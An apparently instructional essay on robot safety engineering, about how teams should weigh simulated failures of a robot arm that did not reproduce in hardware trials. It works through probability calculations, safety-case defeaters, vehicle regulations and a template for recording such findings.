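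The share of hardware trials spent on simulated passes should probably grow as the policy improves, because an early policy has plenty of known failures to fix, while a team close to release needs to know what it has missed. The team should set that share before the first trial, because most trials of simulated passes will succeed and a team short of time will want to cut them first.

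## How should a failure that did not reproduce count in a safety argument?

Some failures found in simulation will not occur when a team tries to reproduce them on hardware. Before the robot goes into use, someone has to decide whether these failures still count against it. Failures that nobody tried to reproduce are a separate matter, since they have no hardware result to interpret.

In an invented example, a robot arm unloads cups from a drying rack while a person stands beside it. In one simulated scenario, a cup sticks in the rack and then suddenly comes loose, and the arm swings into the person's hand. The team reruns the scenario 40 times in simulation, and the arm strikes the hand in 8 runs (20%). They then build the scene with a padded dummy hand and run 14 trials on the real arm without a strike.

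### What a clean trial shows

A hardware trial is clean if the predicted failure does not occur. The 14 clean trials could mean that the simulator is wrong about how easily cups slide out of the rack, or that the crew put the dummy hand two centimetres too far away. Or the arm may strike hands in this situation, but too rarely for 14 trials to show it.

Repeating the trial makes a frequent failure less and less plausible. Let

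- π be the probability, before any hardware trial, that the failure is real,
- r be how often it occurs on the robot if it is real,
- n be the number of clean trials.

If a false alarm never produces a strike on the real arm, then

remaining probability = π × (1 − r)^n / (π × (1 − r)^n + 1 − π)

Suppose the probability π that a simulated failure is real is 50% before any hardware trials, and the chance r that a real failure appears in a given trial is 20%. A real failure would give five clean trials in a row 33% of the time, so after five clean trials the probability that the failure is real is (0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5), or about 25%. After 14 clean trials it is about 4%.

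Both inputs can be disputed. The team can take π from the precision it has measured for similar scenarios. Published precision is probably too high, so using it would make the team more cautious than necessary. With π at 90%, 14 clean trials leave a 28% probability that the failure is real. r is harder to defend, because the 20% came from the simulator, which the team now doubts. The table keeps π at 50% and varies r.

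| Failure rate if the failure is real | After 5 clean trials | After 14 | After 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 4% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 44% | 33% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 49% | 46% | 5% |

Fourteen clean trials are strong evidence against a failure that occurs half the time and almost no evidence against one that occurs 1% of the time.

A team can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, which doesn't require choosing π. After 14 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. That would take about five and a half hours at RoboDojo's pace of 67 seconds per trial, or 837 person-hours at the pedestrian tests' 2.8 person-hours per run.

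Repeating a trial in the same set-up cannot rule out a failure that the set-up itself prevents. Suppose that each time the crew builds the scene, there is a one-in-five chance that some difference from the simulation prevents the strike. If the crew builds the scene only once, 14 trials without a strike leave a 19% probability that the failure is real, and no number of further trials can bring it below 17%. Rebuilding the scene before every trial takes longer, but the crew's mistakes then vary from trial to trial, and 14 trials without a strike leave a probability of about 8%.

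The team should also record how close the arm came to the hand. Fourteen trials in which the arm stayed at least 20 centimetres away are more reassuring than 14 in which it twice came within one centimetre.

### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

The structured argument that engineers make for a system's safety is often called a safety case or an assurance case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the standard parts of a case written with the *Assurance 2.0* method. A *claim* is a statement that something is true of the system, such as "the train is safe". *Evidence* establishes facts that bear on a claim. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the larger claim. A *defeater* is a doubt about or objection to any of these.

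For the robot arm, the main claim might be that it does not injure bystanders. A narrower supporting claim would be that the arm does not strike people's hands while it unloads a rack. The evidence might include 10,000 simulated runs of ordinary tasks without a strike, plus some hardware trials.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. A confirmed strike on the dummy hand would rebut the claim that the arm does not strike hands.

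A strike that occurs in simulation but is not reproduced on hardware is also a defeater, although nobody yet knows which kind. If the strike is real but infrequent, it rebuts the claim. If the simulator is wrong, it undercuts the simulated evidence, and if the crew staged the scene badly, it undercuts the hardware trials. All three cases leave a gap in the safety argument, so reporting that the strike did not happen on the robot does not fully answer the defeater.

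*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that developers search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one, much as safety engineers keep a hazard log. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people building a case for a system tend to read new information as support for it. A hardware trial with no failure is very easy to read that way.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they dismissed one. It also notes that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to use.

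### Dropping the finding as a false alarm

The simplest treatment is to delete the finding after a fixed number of hardware trials without the failure. There is a reasonable case for this, since every simulator produces some failures that could never happen, and investigating them leaves less time for real ones. Requiring developers to account for every simulated failure also gives them a reason to search less. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make a related point about automated driving in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They write that simulated failures that never occur on the road may be tolerable, whereas hazards that the simulation misses are catastrophic.

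Under this rule the team would delete the strike on the hand, since 14 clean trials leave only a 4% probability that it is real. But if the team deletes 50 such findings, it should expect about two of them to be real, or about 12 if it ran only five trials of each.

The point about tolerable false alarms does not justify the rule, because it concerns simulated failures that never happen in reality, and a short run of clean trials cannot show that a failure never happens. One of the example cards by Gohar and colleagues describes a drone whose sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, so it sometimes fails to avoid other aircraft in time. The problem appeared in simulated trials and then in real flights, and it affected 15% of 100 test missions. At that rate, a crew that stopped after eight flights would have had a 27% chance of missing the problem.

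Deleting a finding also loses information that could be useful later. If another search finds the arm hitting a kettle after a pan lid comes loose, someone who still has the record of the cup may see that the two share a cause.

### Keeping the finding open until somebody explains it

Under a stricter rule, the team keeps every finding open until it knows why the simulation and the robot gave different results. The team must be able to test that explanation.

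For the arm, an engineer might measure the force needed to pull a cup out of the rack. Suppose the force is 4 newtons on the real rack and 11 in the simulator. The team corrects the simulated friction, reruns the scenario 1,000 times and sees no strikes. This explanation is much better than a guess that "the physics was off", because the team has measured the error and shown that correcting it removes the failure.

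A simulator fault in the scene is not enough reason to dismiss a failure, because the fault may not have caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues found a contact fault in 40 failures, but damping it turned only 21 of them into successes. The other 19 still failed, so the contact fault does not justify dismissing them.

Even a correct explanation may apply only to the scene the team built. A wet cup, or a rack with worn rubber on its prongs, might need 11 newtons, so the simulator could still be right about how the arm behaves when a cup sticks. The team can find out by adding rubber pads until the real rack also needs 11 newtons, then running the trial again. If the arm lurches into the dummy hand, the failure can happen in kitchens where cups stick this much. If it doesn't, the simulator has a second error, probably in how it models the arm.

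Some findings are easy to explain, like the three that the SaFUZZ drone team traced to its own failure check, but others may remain unexplained for years. Engineers usually can't see why a learned policy chose a particular action, and a disagreement between simulation and hardware that depends on the exact timing of a slip may disappear when somebody tries to measure it. If every finding had to be explained before a robot could be released, developers would be tempted to accept the first plausible explanation or to run fewer searches.

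So a finding can stay open without automatically blocking release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which adapts these methods to large AI models, treats doubts that remain after investigation as a normal part of a safety case and sorts them by type. *Evidential* doubts concern the quality or reliability of evidence, while *contextual* doubts concern conditions outside the developer's control. Developers can manage some contextual doubts by monitoring the system in use. For the arm, the accuracy of the simulated friction is an evidential doubt, which further measurement can reduce. How often people rest a hand beside the rack is a contextual doubt, and the team may be able to learn this only by observing real kitchens.

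### Weighting the finding by probability and severity

The remaining option is to estimate how much harm the finding could still represent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues provide a suitable framework. They define θ as the probability that a system fails in one scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If the scenarios fall into types, then

θ = Σ θ_i × Op_i

where θ_i is the failure rate in scenarios of type i and Op_i is the share of use that they make up. Testing many types of scenario does not by itself reveal θ, because a list of the types covered contains neither quantity. The formula also explains why some failures matter far more than others. The paper cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

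For an unreproduced finding, θ_i is uncertain. Its expected value is the probability that the failure is real, given that it did not reproduce, multiplied by r, the failure rate if it is real. If 1,000 robot arms each carry out 100 tasks a day, and a cup sticks with a hand nearby once in 10,000 tasks, this situation occurs 3,650 times a year across all the arms.

| Failure rate if real | Probability that it is real, after 14 clean trials | Strikes per year if real | Expected strikes per year |
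|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 730 | 31 |
| 5% | 33% | 183 | 60 |
| 1% | 46% | 37 | 17 |

The finding's expected harm is about twice as high at an assumed failure rate of 5% as at 20%, because 14 trials would probably have revealed a 20% failure but could easily miss a 5% one. A team that copies the simulated rate into the calculation can therefore underestimate the remaining harm.

The averages also combine very different outcomes. In the top row, there is a 96% chance of no strikes and a 4% chance of 730 a year. A team could respond by releasing ten arms first. If the 20% rate were real, those ten would produce about seven strikes in a year, enough to notice. But this test could injure people's hands, so it is acceptable only if a strike is mild or if sensors can detect near misses before anybody is hurt.

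The team can measure severity without reproducing the failure by commanding the arm to hit a dummy hand at the speed seen in simulation and recording the force. An expected 31 strikes a year may be tolerable if each is a light tap, but not if the force would break a finger.

This method's weakness is that its result looks more exact than its inputs. Changing π from 50% to 90% raises the result from 31 to 207, and nobody measured the figure of one task in 10,000. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Publishing the inputs beside the result makes such manipulation harder.

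A team can both keep a finding open in its records until somebody explains it and use the finding's weight to decide what to do in the meantime. For the arm, a sensible interim measure would be to limit its speed whenever a hand is within 30 centimetres. This would slow each task slightly, but it would reduce the harm even if nobody finds the cause. If the arm had only put a cup on the wrong shelf, the team could reasonably do nothing until it happened again.

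### The same simulator produced the passes

The team might dismiss the strike because the simulator models contact badly, but the 10,000 simulated tasks without a strike came from the same simulator. If 6,000 of them involved pulling on or holding an object, their results depended on the same contact model and are less reliable too. The other 4,000, in which the gripper was empty, are unaffected, but they provide no evidence about unloading a rack.

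A team can't dismiss the simulated strike as an error in the contact model and still rely on passed tests that depend on that model. Likewise, in the drone study, if the simulator's geofence model is wrong, as the team suspected, simulated tests in which the drone stayed inside the boundary are weak evidence that a real one would.

This argument is limited because the error may be local. The simulator might overstate friction only for objects wedged tightly in a rack, and most of the 6,000 tasks may not involve such objects. The team can check by rerunning all 6,000 with the corrected friction, which would cost about $100 at the price Kshirsagar and Rypkema paid for their simulations. If none of the results change, the passes regain most of their value as evidence. If 30 tasks now end in a strike, the team has 30 new candidate failures. A team that suspects the contact model but has not worked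 out what is wrong with it cannot run this check, which is another reason to insist on a specific explanation.

A team might also answer that its simulator has passed a validation test, so one odd result does not matter. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose such a test, called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let θ_s and θ_r be the failure rates estimated from simulated and real runs. The simulator passes if

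Pr(|θ_s − θ_r| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and 1 − α is the required confidence. Their illustration uses near misses by an automated car:

1. Real driving gives 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%), and simulation gives 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). With ε set at 2 percentage points and the confidence at 95%, the simulator fails, because the calculated probability is only 83%.
2. Doubling the number of simulated runs gives 102 near misses in 4,000 and raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low.
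3. The engineers improve the simulator. It now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 (2.9%) and passes, with a probability just above 95%.
4. They run 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and obtain a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%.

The final interval is narrow, but it describes only the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a rate of about 2.1% to 5.4%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge this and say the team also needs evidence about the quality of the physical models and how engineers developed them.

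They also warn that the test can approve a bad simulator when failures are rare. A robot that fails in one task in 1,000 has a 61% chance of completing 500 real trials without failing, and a simulator that could never show a failure would match that record. Similar failure rates in simulation and on hardware can also come from different failures, so passing the test does not settle whether the strike on the hand is real. For both reasons, the test is more useful for rejecting a simulator than for defending one.

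### A simulator that is pessimistic on purpose

Engineers sometimes make a simulator harsher than reality, for example by making the simulated hand larger than a real one or delaying the arm's reactions. Such a simulator can be expected to produce false alarms, but a robot that passes in it should also pass under normal conditions. A team using one could therefore dismiss a simulated strike that did not reproduce and still count the simulated passes as evidence of safety.

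This is a good reply if the bias makes every relevant scenario harder, but many errors make some scenarios harder and others easier. Excessive friction is pessimistic for cups, which stick in the rack, but optimistic for a knife, which becomes less likely to slip out of the gripper. Hickok's simulated bin was too heavy, which made the task easier, although a heavier bin sounds like a harder test.

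The reply therefore needs evidence of three things. The team should have chosen the bias and written it down before the search, because any simulator error can be described as caution afterwards. It should show the direction of the bias's effect separately for each safety claim, by varying the setting in simulation and checking that the failure rate never falls as conditions get harsher. It should also test the robot in randomly chosen scenarios that passed in simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of these scenarios again takes 299 trials without a failure, each in a different scenario.

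Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest a formal version as future work, in which a team would show with, say, 95% probability that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one. That would support using the simulated rate as an upper limit. The simulator could still underestimate failures in some scenarios, because many false alarms with cups could offset a few missed failures with knives.

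### What the rules for automated vehicles require

The most detailed public rules on simulated evidence concern vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how authorities should judge whether a simulation is credible enough to support an approval. The manufacturer has to explain the simulation's assumptions and known limits, compare it with real measurements, estimate the uncertainty in its results and document all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking but did not change Part 4. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems also has an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

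Part 4 does not cover simulated failures that do not reproduce. It has no rule on how many physical trials a manufacturer must run before dismissing one, or on whether the manufacturer must report it.

UL 4600, the standards organisation UL's standard for evaluating autonomous products (2023), requires developers to write a safety case and provides long lists of what the case must consider. The standard's scope includes the effects of "potentially imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models", but the scope statement does not mention simulated failures that were not reproduced. Developers may exclude a condition from the vehicle's permitted use, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. For example, the safety case for a vehicle that is not supposed to drive in snow must still consider snow, because it can fall without being forecast.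 A safety case may also draw on conformance with other standards, including ISO 21448, which deals with hazards in road vehicles that arise without any part having broken.

The right-hand column of the table is inference. It applies these general duties to a case that Part 4 and UL's scope statement do not mention.

| Source | What it requires | What this implies for an unreproduced finding (inferred) |
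|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents showing that the manufacturer explored enough input combinations to find those in which the simulation behaves unrealistically | If the manufacturer blames the simulator for a finding, that scenario belongs in these documents |
| European Commission | An assessment that defines the range of conditions in which simulated results count | Blaming the contact model narrows that range, for passes as well as failures |
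| European Commission | The ability to rerun a random simulation exactly, and to trace each result to its set-up | An auditor can replay the finding |
| European Commission | Safety margins that depend on the uncertainty in the simulated results | An unexplained disagreement with hardware calls for a larger margin |
| European Commission | Yearly evidence that safety in service is consistent with the assessment before sale | If a dismissed failure occurs in use, the manufacturer has to account for it |
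| UL | An argument for the safety of each exclusion | "Nobody should load a wet rack" is incomplete without an account of what the arm does if somebody does |

Both documents cover vehicles, so a team building a robot arm or a humanoid can use them only as a model and has to check the standards for its own product separately. For arms that work beside people, the University of York offers guidance on a method called SASSI, which uses the safety analysis to decide which accidents and hazards to monitor in simulation and then steers the tests towards them. This guidance is not a standard, but it would help a team find the strike on the hand.

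### A record of unreproduced findings

The *Defeater Cards* template is a good starting point for a record. Gohar and colleagues organise it by what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised and reviewed it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. They tried it on a drone and on a molecular device for uses such as drug delivery, but have not yet studied how other engineers use it. They caution that full documentation takes a lot of time. A team can limit the work by keeping one record for each suspected failure mode and listing the individual scenarios in it.

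The table adapts the template to findings that did not reproduce, adding fields for the clean trials, the remaining probability and the simulated passes that depend on the same model. The entries continue the arm example, after the team has measured the friction but before it has tried the rack with rubber pads.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, date and versions | Finding 17, 3 March. Versions of the policy, simulator and gripper. |
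| Scenario | Saved simulation file and random seed, so that anyone can replay it |
| Claim affected | "The arm does not strike people's hands while unloading a rack" |
| Simulated result | Strike in 8 of 40 reruns |
| Hardware result | No strike in 14 trials. Closest approach 6 cm. |
| Known differences in the set-up | Dummy hand placed to within 1 cm. Rack dry and new. Crew did not rebuild the scene between trials. |
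| Remaining probability, with its inputs | 4% if the real rate is 20%, 33% if it is 5%. Both start from 50%, the measured precision for contact scenarios. |
| Severity and exposure | Force on the dummy hand at the simulated speed. Guess of one situation in 10,000 tasks. |
| Suspected cause and evidence | Simulated friction too high (11 newtons against 4). Correcting it removed the strike in 1,000 reruns. |
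| Evidence that shares the cause | 6,000 simulated passes that involve contact. Rerun due by 20 March. |
| Status | Open. The alternatives are explained, mitigated, and accepted as a remaining risk. |
| Response and its limits | Lower speed within 30 cm of a hand. Does not work if the camera cannot see the hand. |
| Reviewers and disagreements | One controls engineer and one safety engineer. The safety engineer wants a trial with a wet rack before closing. |
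| Reasons to reopen or retest | New gripper or policy, a different rack, or any near miss in use |

The field for disagreements is important because, as Gohar and colleagues argue in recommending that rejected arguments be preserved, a later reviewer can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. If a wet rack causes a strike two years later, a reviewer will be able to see from the record that somebody had asked for a trial with a wet rack.

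A complete form can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including doubts to make a safety case look stronger. For example, a team could fill its records with cases of misplaced cups and leave out the case involving the hand. One safeguard is to compare the records with the original list of candidates, to check that every candidate tried on hardware is recorded as either a confirmed failure or an unreproduced finding. Another is to have someone outside the team pick a few closed records at random and try to reproduce the failures again.
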